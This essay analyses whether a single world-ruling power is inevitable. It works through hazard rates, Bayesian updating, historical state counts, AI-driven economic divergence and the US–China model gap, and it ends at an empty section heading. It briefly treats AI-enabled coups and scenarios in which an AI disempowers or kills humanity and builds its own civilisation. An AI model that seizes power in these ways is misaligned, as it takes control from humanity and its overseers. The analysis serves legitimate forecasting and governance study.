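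Past experience alone cannot decide between them, because the answer depends on the distant future. Suppose two worlds have identical histories for 700 years, during which the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 1% of itself every year, to just under 0.001%. In one world the decline then continues, and the chance that a singleton ever forms from that point on is less than 0.1%. In the other the hazard stays at that level, so a singleton is certain to form eventually, and more likely than not within 80,000 years.

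## What does the absence of a world government so far tell us?

No government has ever ruled the whole world, which would be surprising if the yearly chance of unification had been high for a long time. This is some evidence against a high formation hazard in the past, but it cannot establish how large the hazard will be in the distant future. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how many years there were in which the world could realistically have unified.

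In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on whether competition or deliberate choice will shape the long run, Assadi gives two readings of the past. On the first, the long growth of political units, a trend Bostrom also relies on, will continue until there is a world government. On the second, no single state has ever ruled everyone, so the simplest forecast is that there will continue to be competing powers.

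### How many years should count?

States have existed for about 5,000 years. If the annual chance of a world state forming had been 0.1% throughout, the chance of never seeing one would be about 0.7%. Counting all 5,000 years therefore gives strong evidence that the annual chance has been well below 0.1%.

But for most of those years, no one could have formed a world government. A Roman emperor could not have governed the Americas, which he did not know existed. Finnveden and colleagues, in their study for Forethought, observe that a world government has not been technologically feasible for very long, so its absence so far is weak evidence about its future likelihood. Assadi makes the same point about the technology a government would need to solve global coordination problems.

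Measurements of past empires support the idea that the limits of administration capped the size of states. In *Size and Duration of Empires*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1978) used historical atlases to estimate the areas of the world's largest empires since 3000 BC. He found three sudden jumps in size, which he attributes to the emergence of cities around 2800 BC, better ways of delegating power around 600 BC, and faster communication around AD 1600. If administrative limits did cap the size of states, the chance of world unification in any given year was practically zero for most of history, for a reason that may no longer apply.

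Nobody can say exactly when a world state became feasible. One natural starting point is around 1850, after the telegraph had made near-instant long-distance communication possible. Another is 1945, when the United Nations was founded and the first nuclear weapons exploded. Counting from 1945 to 2026 gives 81 years without unification. If the annual chance of unification were 5%, the probability of going that long without it would be under 2%. At 1% a year the probability is 44%, and at 0.1% it is 92%. Starting in 1850 lowers the last two figures to 17% and 84%. The modern record is therefore good evidence against an annual chance of several per cent, but almost no evidence against one of 0.1%.

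The lack of a plausible candidate for world ruler also means little. Assadi imagines someone in AD 600 asking whether one state would come to control all of the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious approach, studying the prospects of the Persian and Byzantine empires, would have missed the rise of Islam.

No present institution is a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because none could stop a great power from defying it. This is true even if a world government already exists, or is emerging, under globalised capitalism, as some argue according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006).

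### A forecast for the year 2000

In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that one of three things would happen by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". Human life would end, a catastrophe would reduce the survivors to barbarism, or a single government holding all the major weapons would unify the world. He presented the same three outcomes to German readers in *Der Weg zum Weltstaat* ("The Road to the World-State"). Russell wanted a world government but thought friendly negotiation would never produce one. He proposed that the English-speaking countries form a military alliance, offer others large inducements to join, and eventually threaten any great power that still refused.

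None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by 2000, and none has happened since. In 2021 the British online magazine UnHerd suggested several things he might have failed to foresee, including divine providence and the enduring power of conservatism. But Russell may simply have assumed far too high a hazard. Being 95% sure that one of three events will happen within fifty years implies a combined hazard of nearly 6% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1950 to 2026 without any of them is about 1%. Russell's failure is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who expects unification within a lifetime, but little reason to doubt a hazard of 0.1% a year, which gives a 93% chance of seeing no world government in those 76 years.

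The economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's failed forecast at length in *Is World Government Inevitable?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He still tends to think that a government of the world or the solar system is very likely in the long run.

Hanson cites opinion polls as part of his evidence. In March 1951, 49% of Americans wanted to strengthen the United Nations into a world government with control over every nation's armed forces, including their own, and 36% did not. In 1993, 58% of Americans surveyed thought that a limited, democratic world government would be essential or helpful for law enforcement. A survey of nearly 22,000 people in 19 countries in 2006 and 2007 found that large majorities favored giving the UN a standing peacekeeping force and the power to regulate the international arms trade. In July 2026, Hanson added a note that about 72% of the world had recently supported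 a democratic world government focused on global issues.

These polls show that the idea is popular, but not that it has a substantial chance of being carried out. If anything, the 1951 result weakens the inference from popularity to likelihood, since 75 years later the US government still has sole control of the American armed forces. Support is also lowest in the countries where it may matter most. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research*, a post on an international law blog, reports that the United States was the only country surveyed without a majority in favour, at 45%, and that support tends to be stronger in less powerful countries. Many of the proposals that people endorse also fall well short of a singleton, such as a UN with its own peacekeepers, which could not disarm a nuclear power.

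Hanson's other reason is the history of China, which he takes to suggest that a "world" government is hard to stop once it has started. He quotes a study that attributes the Chinese empire's endurance to ideas that took hold before the empire existed. During the centuries of war before unification in 221 BC, thinkers of rival schools agreed that only the political unity of the whole known civilised world could bring lasting peace, and that one monarch should rule it. This history is also relevant to how a world government might form, because prolonged division produced a demand for unity. But China is a single case, chosen because it did unify. Europe never reunited, despite the memory of Rome and repeated attempts to restore it.

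In another post, *World Government*, Hanson thinks it quite likely that people will soon try a stronger world government. He points to the growth of governments and firms, a few nearly global empires, and serious attempts at world domination. Given those attempts, it is hard to believe that nobody will ever try again. They all failed, but so few failures are consistent with any chance of success from zero to one in ten.

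### What the growth of states implies about timing

Several researchers have tried to estimate when a world state might arrive by extrapolating the growth of political units. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a lecture published in 2005, estimates that there were around half a million independent political units, most of them villages, at the peak in about 1500 BC, and that the number has since fallen to 193. He calls the trend towards a world state irresistible, but thinks completing it would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

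*Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera 1997) counts states using an "effective number" that gives more weight to large ones, because a simple count treats Monaco and China as equals. It is calculated by squaring each state's share of the world's land, adding up the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. Four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land have an effective number of 3, the same as three equal states. By this measure, the world had perhaps a million political units before the first states formed, and 24 in 1995. An exponential curve fitted to the data reaches a single state around the year 3800. Using population instead of land moves the date to about 4300.

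Other extrapolations give a wide range of dates. Taagepera cites earlier work that put the arrival of a single state around 2200, 2300 and 3500. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, fitted a quadratic curve to 12,000 years of political integration and concluded that a world state will probably appear by 5000. The most recent estimates, in Taagepera and Nemčok's *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024), are 3700 by area and 5000 by population. Their companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024), uses the largest state's share of the world instead and gets 4400 and 5300. They consider a single world state highly unlikely much before 3000.

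These dates imply rough annual chances of unification. An even chance by 2200, forecast in 1967, works out to an average of about 0.3% a year. An even chance by 3800, forecast in 1997, works out to about 0.04%, and one by 5300 to about 0.02%. If the annual chance had been constant at any of these levels, the probability that the world would have stayed divided since 1945 would be at least 78%. The conversion is crude because a trend spreads the chance unevenly over time, and Taagepera's curve puts almost none of it in the next six centuries.

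The extrapolations have serious weaknesses even as guides to timing. The effective number of states by area reached its lowest value, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land, and has risen since. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a paper on the changing scale of cities and empires, attributes part of this reversal to decolonisation, which created many smaller states, and maintains that the longer trend continues despite it. That may be right, but Taagepera gives a reason to think the longer trend could end. Record-breaking empires often grew by claiming thinly populated land, such as steppe, desert and tundra. States have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so any state that sets a new record must gain land from another state.

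The trend toward unification looks even weaker when measured by population rather than land area. Taagepera finds that the effective number of states by population was already down to about 5 around AD 100. It was about 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995, so by this measure the world has not become more unified in nineteen centuries.

### Updating on 81 years of division

The lack of unification so far could mean that the hazard is small or that it is zero. The difference hardly matters for the next century, but it determines whether a singleton is certain in the long run. Bayes' rule shows how far the evidence should shift belief from one hypothesis to the other. It multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one.

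Suppose that in 1945 someone gives 10% credence to a hazard of zero and 90% to some constant hazard above zero. A hazard of zero makes 81 years without unification certain. If *L* is the probability of those 81 years under the alternative, the credence in zero by 2026 should be

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*L*).

If the alternative is a hazard of exactly 0.1% a year, *L* is 0.999^81, or about 0.922. The credence in zero rises only from 10% to about 10.8%, because 81 years without a world government was likely under both hypotheses.

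Suppose instead that the alternative is a uniform prior, which treats every yearly hazard between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *L* is then the average of (1 − *p*)^81 over all those values of *p*, which is 1/82, or about 0.012. The credence in a zero hazard rises to about 90%. After the same 81 years, a person who thought unification almost certain in the long run now thinks it very unlikely.

The large shift comes from the uniform prior, which puts 99% of its weight on hazards above 1% a year and half on hazards above 50%. Eighty-one years without a world government rule out nearly all of these, and most of their credence moves to a hazard of zero. But few people ever believed the hazard was that high. The uniform prior implies an even chance of a world government within the first year, by 1946. Tom Davidson objected to the same feature in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021),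 a report for Open Philanthropy on when AGI would arrive, calling a 50% chance on the first trial "implausibly high".

The answer also depends on the unit of time. With a uniform prior over the monthly hazard, the credence that the hazard is zero would be 99% after 81 years, but with a uniform prior over the hazard per decade, it would be 50% after eight decades. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* discusses this inconsistency and warns that the rule based on a uniform prior does especially badly when the event is likely to take a long time and the observation period has been short. Both conditions hold for world government.

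Davidson addresses this by using common sense and comparable cases to choose the chance of success in the first trial. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and estimates that chance with a generalisation of Laplace's rule. In the simplest generalisation, if the first-year chance is 1%, the probability of *n* years without success is 99/(99 + *n*). The table compares this with other ways of filling in the 90%.

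| Assumption about the hazard if it is not zero | Chance of 81 years without unification | Credence in zero afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1% a year | 92% | 10.8% |
| Between one in a billion and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely | 76% | 13% |
| Between 0 and 1%, with every value equally likely | 68% | 14% |
| Unknown, with a 1% chance in the first year | 55% | 17% |
| Exactly 1% a year | 44% | 20% |
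| Between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely | 1.2% | 90% |

All of these assumptions except the uniform prior over everything leave the credence that the hazard is zero between about 11% and 20%. Given unlimited time, the probability of an eventual singleton equals the credence that the hazard is above zero, so after 81 years it is still at least 80% under every assumption. More generally, the eventual probability depends mainly on one's credence that the total hazard is infinite, which a short record barely changes.

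A much longer record of division would change the result. If the alternative to a zero chance of unification is 0.1% a year, the credence in zero reaches 50% after about 2,200 years. If the alternative is 0.001% a year, that takes about 220,000 years. Someone who sets the alternative at 0.1% and thinks unification has been possible for 5,000 years should already be 94% confident that it is impossible. The result therefore depends more on when a world state is taken to have become feasible than on any refinement of the statistics.

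The hazard could also be declining, rather than constant or zero. A hazard that starts at 1% and falls by 1% of its value each year gives a 57% chance of 81 years without unification, and so does a constant hazard of about 0.69%. Those 81 years therefore don't favour either hypothesis over the other.

### Why a divided world can look settled

The world has stayed divided, and it seems to return to division after every shock. Napoleon and Hitler each conquered much of Europe, but within a few years of each defeat several great powers were competing again. This pattern could be taken as evidence that division is the world's natural condition and will last.

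Some processes that must eventually reach an absorbing state first settle into a stable pattern, which mathematicians call a quasi-stationary distribution, and may keep to it for a very long time. *Pre-Convergence Behavior and Quasi-Stationary Distributions* (Bervoets and Faure, 2025) illustrates this with a model of opinion in which two communities of equal size choose between two candidates. At each step, one person, picked at random, meets two others and changes sides only if both support the other candidate. Nine meetings in ten are with members of the person's own community. Unanimity is certain to come eventually, and it is an absorbing state because nobody can change sides once everyone supports the same candidate.

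In the simulations, total support stays close to fifty-fifty for almost the whole run. With 50 people in each community, one candidate's share sometimes falls to about 35% or rises to about 60%, then returns to the middle. The two communities usually hold opposite views, with about 85% of one and 15% of the other supporting a given candidate. Unanimity arrives abruptly, but with 200 people in each community it takes more than 1.5 million steps on average. A run with 500 in each had still not reached it after 10 billion steps.

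This behaviour fits the argument for an inevitable singleton well. In a quasi-stationary pattern, the probabilities of the various divided conditions, given that absorption has not yet happened, stay the same from one step to the next. The chance of absorption at the next step is an average over those conditions, so it stays the same too. A divided world that had settled into such a pattern would have a constant formation hazard, as the argument's first premise requires. Its long stability would not be evidence that unification was impossible. A failed bid for world power would not show that unification was near, just as a dip to 35% in the model does not show that absorption is near.

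But a constant hazard can be too small to matter. Bervoets and Faure prove that, for a broad class of such processes, the waiting time grows exponentially with population size if the system's average motion pulls it towards some condition other than absorption. If one step of the model were a year, the run with 500 people in each community would already have outlasted the few billion years in which the Earth can support life. World politics has far fewer major players than that, which might make the wait much shorter. However, states are not voters, and nobody has measured how strongly the balance of power pulls the world back towards division.

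Taagepera's two series suggest different answers about whether such a pull exists. The effective number of states by area has fallen from about a million to 24, which looks like a slow drift towards unity rather than movement around a fixed level. By population, the number has risen and fallen since about AD 100 without any clear direction, much as support for the two candidates does in the model. If population is the better guide, extrapolating a trend is the wrong way to date a world state, because unification would be a rare and sudden break from the earlier pattern, without warning.

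## Does new technology raise or lower the chance of unification?

New technology can raise or lower the yearly chance of unification. The telegraph made a world state easier to run by letting governments send orders across oceans. Nuclear weapons later made one harder to impose, because fairly small states could use them to deter much larger ones. Artificial intelligence could have either effect, and researchers disagree about which will be larger.

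The answer depends on how unification would happen. Assadi considers voluntary transfer of power and conquest, and says conquest could become possible if one country's economy outgrew all the others or if weapons changed so that attack became much easier than defence. Any real case would probably mix consent and force, since nearly every country joining a world government willingly is much easier to imagine than every country doing so.

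### Giving up power by agreement

National governments might hand power to international bodies, gradually or all at once. These bodies generally cannot now use force against a state that defies them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any country it believes is building nuclear weapons. Assadi writes that if such bodies could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government. Countries are also already converging in less formal ways. Countries with very different politics regulate human cloning similarly, and Hanson has argued that national elites could merge into a single global elite that governs the world in practice.

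New technology can increase the demand for a singleton. Bostrom thinks support for one could grow if the problems that only a singleton can solve become more pressing, such as arms races in new weapons or a wasteful race to colonise space. But he also thinks people might resist a singleton because they see its harms and risks as greater than its benefits.

Technology can also remove obstacles to agreement. Rational states sometimes fail to reach a bargain that would benefit all of them because they have different information about their relative strength. The United States cannot easily prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without revealing facts that would help an enemy destroy them. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, might one day solve this problem. States also fail to agree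 because nobody can hold them to their promises. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a possible remedy in which two countries build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty and inspect each other's systems to check that they do.

But states that can make reliable promises need a common ruler less. Assadi treats better bargaining as a way for separate states to solve shared problems without a world government. However, an unbreakable worldwide treaty enforced by machines could be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. Better tools for keeping promises may therefore make a world state less likely and this looser kind of singleton more likely.

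Bostrom lists several technologies that might help a singleton form, including surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI. But he says cryptography could obstruct singletons that rely on strong central control, especially as more of life and the economy moves online. Zero-knowledge proofs are also a form of cryptography, so advances in the field could both hinder a world dictatorship and help a world treaty.

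### Conquest after uneven growth

The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and turned a politically marginal country into a leading military and diplomatic power. Assadi suggests that another acceleration might raise a country's share from about 15%, roughly where China and the United States are now, to something like 95%.

This second jump is much larger than Britain's. To go from 1% to 15% of world output, Britain had to grow about seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world combined. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%. To reach 95%, it would have to grow more than a hundredfold relative to the rest, though 75% would still be an enormous advantage.

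AI that can improve its own design might cause explosive growth, or growth might speed up more moderately, as it did with industrialisation. A gap between countries could open even without any acceleration, if some stagnated while their rivals kept growing at modern rates. At 3% a year an economy grows about nineteenfold in a century, so a coalition with 15% of world output could reach about 77% in a hundred years if no other economy grew. But growth might speed up in several countries at about the same time, which would leave the balance of power largely unchanged.

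Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines explosive growth. In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years, and two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. Artificial general intelligence could change this by letting a country use its output to build more workers (computers and robots), which would produce more output. The growth rate would rise as the economy got larger, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

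In the simplest version of the model, output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is therefore *k* times current output. If one economy starts out twice as large as another, it is three times as large by the time it has doubled, and eleven times as large by the time it has grown tenfold. An economy that starts with only a 1% lead is twice as large as its rival once it has grown a hundredfold, and eleven times as large once it has grown a thousandfold.

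MacAskill relies on this kind of growth in the Forethought essay. He argues that even a small lead could soon become decisive during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. He expects one country or a coalition of allies to become far more powerful than all the others, even if the world prevents power from concentrating in a very small group.

The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it gives infinite output at a finite date. Growth would eventually reach the limits of technology, and countries that had fallen behind could then catch up. Forethought suggests that the leading country could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate economically. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could seize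 much more than 60% of those resources.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about 25% of world output, by Forethought's figures, and the countries with the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow all the others together. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. It estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

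Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country can make everything it needs, especially advanced chips. Forethought supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. That would be ruinous today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about nineteen months.

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could try to outgrow the rest together. But the members of even a very rich alliance could still turn on one another, so the alliance would not be a singleton. Forethought illustrates the danger with a hundred people who have equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them combine to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the 51, although a shared ideology or a strong government could hold the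 winning group together.

A single company might conceivably outgrow the world too. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines. If these doubled in number every month, they would be worth about $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Forethought's author at first bet against such fast growth, expecting each doubling to take about a year, but later came to think the scenario more plausible.

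*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, models the same question and finds two stable patterns. In one, the leader's advantage fades because technology spreads or the leader cannot build new capital quickly enough. In the other, feedback passes a critical level and even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. AI that improves itself is one source of feedback, but a leader can also learn from the data its deployed systems generate and invest its higher income in infrastructure that rivals cannot match. A follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later.

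A companion post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports results for 4,000 combinations of assumptions. Between 40% and 60% of them produced a hundredfold gap in income that was still widening. The share depended on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital could adjust. These results suggest that a runaway lead does not require unusual assumptions, but the percentages are not probabilities of domination, because a different range of assumptions would have changed them.

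### Can a leader keep its technology to itself?

The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that a leader has to discover new technology, while its followers can copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that used extra computing time to reason before it answered, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy access to a company's model and train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations were distilling American models with growing sophistication,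 partly to make up for American limits on their access to chips.

Advanced manufacturing might spread just as widely. Forethought imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build new kinds of robots with the machines they already have. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the robots would be too, and they would build the next generation there. American companies would compete to sell this help, and stopping them would reduce American income. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

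A democracy might never agree on such an effort, but a small group that had seized power might. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group could block any trade that helped other countries catch up. Plotters have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects capable AI and robots to end this dependence, so that a country's military power has little to do with its population size. Another Forethought study, *AI-Enabled Coups*, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup in one country would not unify the world, but it could lead a dominant country with many competing interests to pursue global dominance single-mindedly. It could also frighten other countries into uniting against that country.

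Carvalho's own scenario, which he describes as a tail risk, leads to two centres of power. AI companies absorb a large part of the world economy, mainly in the United States and China, and become part of each country's security apparatus. They can then punish a foreign country by denying it access to systems it depends on. How far this goes depends on how cheaply others can catch up with the best models. This world would still be multipolar, but one decisive contest could produce a singleton.

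### Weapons, defence and deterrence

A rich country can't always conquer a poor one. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul with artillery. Assadi thinks that a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5% of world output might have significant leverage over one with 95%. The more technology favours defence, the larger an economic lead must be, and the faster it must develop, to allow conquest.

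If technology favours attack strongly enough, a country might conquer the world without a large economic lead. Assadi's example is an easy way to block nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power had it, that country could attack others without fear of retaliation. If every country had it, nuclear deterrence would disappear, and the country with the best conventional forces might prevail.

A missile shield makes conquest easier in both cases, even though it sounds purely defensive. This complicates the idea that governments could keep the world multipolar by supporting defensive technology. Vaccines and secure software help a weak country withstand a strong one and do little to help an aggressor attack, whereas a missile shield protects an aggressor from retaliation. Support for defence would lower the formation hazard only if it favoured technologies that do not weaken deterrence.

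AI could strengthen defence in the same uneven way. A defender can use AI to detect attacks sooner and to find and fix weaknesses in its software before an attacker exploits them. But an attacker with much better AI might find weaknesses that the defender's systems miss. AI-assisted defence therefore protects weaker countries best when their AI is not far behind the leader's.

Countries might also deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a scenario of "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which rival powers keep one another from getting too far ahead by threatening sabotage, much as nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening retaliation. The threat works only if rivals discover a dangerous project in time and respond firmly. In another of the post's scenarios, they discover a secret project but accept token concessions,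 and the leader uses the extra months to gain a decisive advantage. The post compares this to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which foreign governments first inspected two years after a defector revealed it.

The post gives a chance of about 17% that one nation gains control, 25% that the outcome is multipolar, and 58% that humanity is destroyed or disempowered. These are one person's guesses, and the categories do not match Bostrom's. In one "multipolar" story, the nuclear powers jointly build a superintelligence that shapes the rest of history according to their wishes. That superintelligence could well be a singleton, and so could an AI that had taken power from humanity. On these figures, the chance of a singleton could be anything from 17% to nearly 100%, depending on what counts as one.

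### How far ahead are the leaders?

If a small lead can grow into dominance, the size of today's leads matters. American companies make the best public AI models, and the closest foreign competitors are Chinese. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning others can download them and run them on their own computers. A country without a leading AI company can therefore still use a model fairly close to the best.

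In the spring of 2026 the gap between American and Chinese AI models seemed to be widening. According to The Decoder, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model, performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's report suggested.

Later reports mostly showed the gap narrowing. In July the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap in performance and put it at 6% in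 June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a proprietary model had first matched 93 days earlier. The leading public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

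The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. It grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, so the figure depends partly on when it is measured. At release, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which shows no steady trend. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lead that would matter in a race for dominance could be longer than the public one.

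The gap could widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. To assess whether China could catch up if American companies slowed down, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The distinction would matter just as much if the United States tried to pull away, because the present gap depends partly on how much copying it fails to prevent.

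The same lag in months puts a follower at a greater disadvantage when growth is faster. If economies double every thirty years, a follower three months behind is about 0.6% smaller than the leader. If they doubled every month, it would be one-eighth the leader's size. Followers could therefore shorten their lag and still become weaker relative to the leader if growth sped up enough. The narrowing of 2026 is evidence that technology spreads quickly now, but it does not rule out a decisive lead during an intelligence explosion.

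### Why a brief peak matters

The formation hazard may rise sharply while AI is transforming the world, then fall once the new balance of power has settled. Even a brief peak could make a singleton likely. If the hazard is 5% a year for twenty years, the chance that the world stays divided throughout is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A singleton therefore has about a 64% chance of forming, even if the hazard is zero afterwards.

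| Hazard during the peak | Length of the peak | Chance that a singleton forms | Time needed at 0.001% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 20 years | 18% | about 20,000 years |
| 5% a year | 5 years | 23% | about 26,000 years |
| 5% a year | 20 years | 64% | about 103,000 years |
| 10% a year | 20 years | 88% | about 211,000 years |
| 5% a year | 60 years | 95% | about 308,000 years |

The last column gives the time in which a constant hazard of 0.001% a year would produce the same chance. Twenty years at 5% a year produce the same chance as about 100,000 years at 0.001%.

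Several routes to unification can together produce a high peak in the yearly chance. If that chance is 2% from uneven growth, 2% from a change in weapons and 1% from voluntary agreement, the total is just under 5%. But nobody has shown that the yearly chance will come close to that. Conquest through growth, for instance, requires three things to happen. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI gives some country more than half of world output, a 25% chance that this country then stops its technology from spreading, and a 40% chance that its rivals then fail to deter or defeat it. The chance of all three is 5% over the whole transition, not per year. The forum post's 17% chance of control by one nation comes to about 0.9% a year if spread evenly over twenty years.

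The record since 1945 is little help in estimating how high the chance of unification might peak, because none of those years included an intelligence explosion. Estimates have to rely on evidence about how fast AI spreads, how well deterrence works and whether governments can control exports. That evidence is incomplete, but researchers can gather more of it, which they cannot do for the politics of the next million years.

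Suppose two people agree that the hazard will be 5% a year for the next twenty years. One thinks it will then stay at a low level above zero for ever, so a singleton is certain eventually. The other thinks it will drop to zero, so the world may stay divided for ever. Both put the chance of a singleton within twenty years at 64%, and they disagree only about the 36% of cases in which the world is still divided after that.

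## Could the world reach a different permanent state first?

A world that is still divided after advanced AI arrives may unify later, but it may also enter another absorbing state, meaning one it can never leave. Its powers might become impossible to conquer, for example, or humanity might die out. The argument that a small yearly chance makes a singleton inevitable over time applies equally to these outcomes.

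Suppose that every year the world has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming permanently divided. Permanent division is then inevitable by the same reasoning used to argue that a singleton is inevitable. Hellman used it to conclude that nuclear war is inevitable. A singleton and permanent division cannot both be inevitable, because a permanently divided world never unifies. The faulty premise is that the formation hazard stays above some floor in every year that begins without a singleton. If permanent division is possible, then some futures have no singleton and a formation hazard of zero. Anyone who asserts the premise therefore assumes that the world cannot reach a rival permanent state.

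### Dividing up the futures

Suppose that each year an unsettled world has a chance *a* of becoming a permanent singleton, *b* of becoming permanently plural (divided among powers that will never unify) and *c* of going extinct. If these chances never change, the chance that the world is still unsettled after *n* years is (1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)^*n*, which approaches zero. The chance that a singleton forms in the following year is *a* times that number. Adding up these chances over all years gives a geometric series, and its sum is

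*a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*).

The formula can also be understood without the series. In whatever year the world settles into a permanent state, the odds of the three outcomes are *a* to *b* to *c*, so the probability of a singleton is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*).

If the yearly chance is 0.1% for a singleton, 0.1% for permanent plurality and 0.05% for extinction, the eventual chances are 40% for a singleton, 40% for permanent plurality and 20% for extinction.

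| Singleton, per year | Permanent plurality, per year | Extinction, per year | Average wait until the world settles | Futures ending in a singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 years | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 400 years | 40% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 40,000 years | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.001% | about 980 years | 98% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.05% | about 660 years | 0.7% |

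Making all three chances a hundred times smaller lengthens the wait but doesn't change the shares. Making only the singleton's chance a hundred times smaller cuts its share from 40% to less than 1%. Much of the original argument's appeal was that, with a singleton as the only permanent state, people could agree on the outcome even if their estimates of the hazard differed by a factor of a hundred. Once there are rivals, a difference that large can change which outcome they should expect. A defender of the argument doesn't have to rule them out completely, though, because a singleton remains very likely if rivals are rare enough compared with unification.

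Testing whether the yearly chances have a finite sum leads to the same conclusion. Today's estimate of the chance that the world unifies in a given year shrinks towards zero the further away that year is, because by then the world has probably settled into a different permanent state.

Real chances will change over time, and an outcome that becomes possible early has an advantage. Suppose that unification has a 5% chance in each of the next twenty years, during which neither rival is possible, and that the 40% example applies afterwards. A singleton forms in 64% of futures during those twenty years and in 40% of the remaining 36% later, for a total of about 78%. If permanent plurality has those early chances instead, perhaps because of a rush into space, a singleton forms in only about 14% of futures.

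Only extinctions that end the whole contest should count towards *c*. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would build a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. If half of all extinctions restarted the contest with the same chances, the singleton's share in the example would rise from 40% to about 44%. MacAskill also expects that an AI that killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. That civilisation might have one ruler or several, so some human extinctions may belong under *a* or *b*.

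### How a balance of power could become permanent

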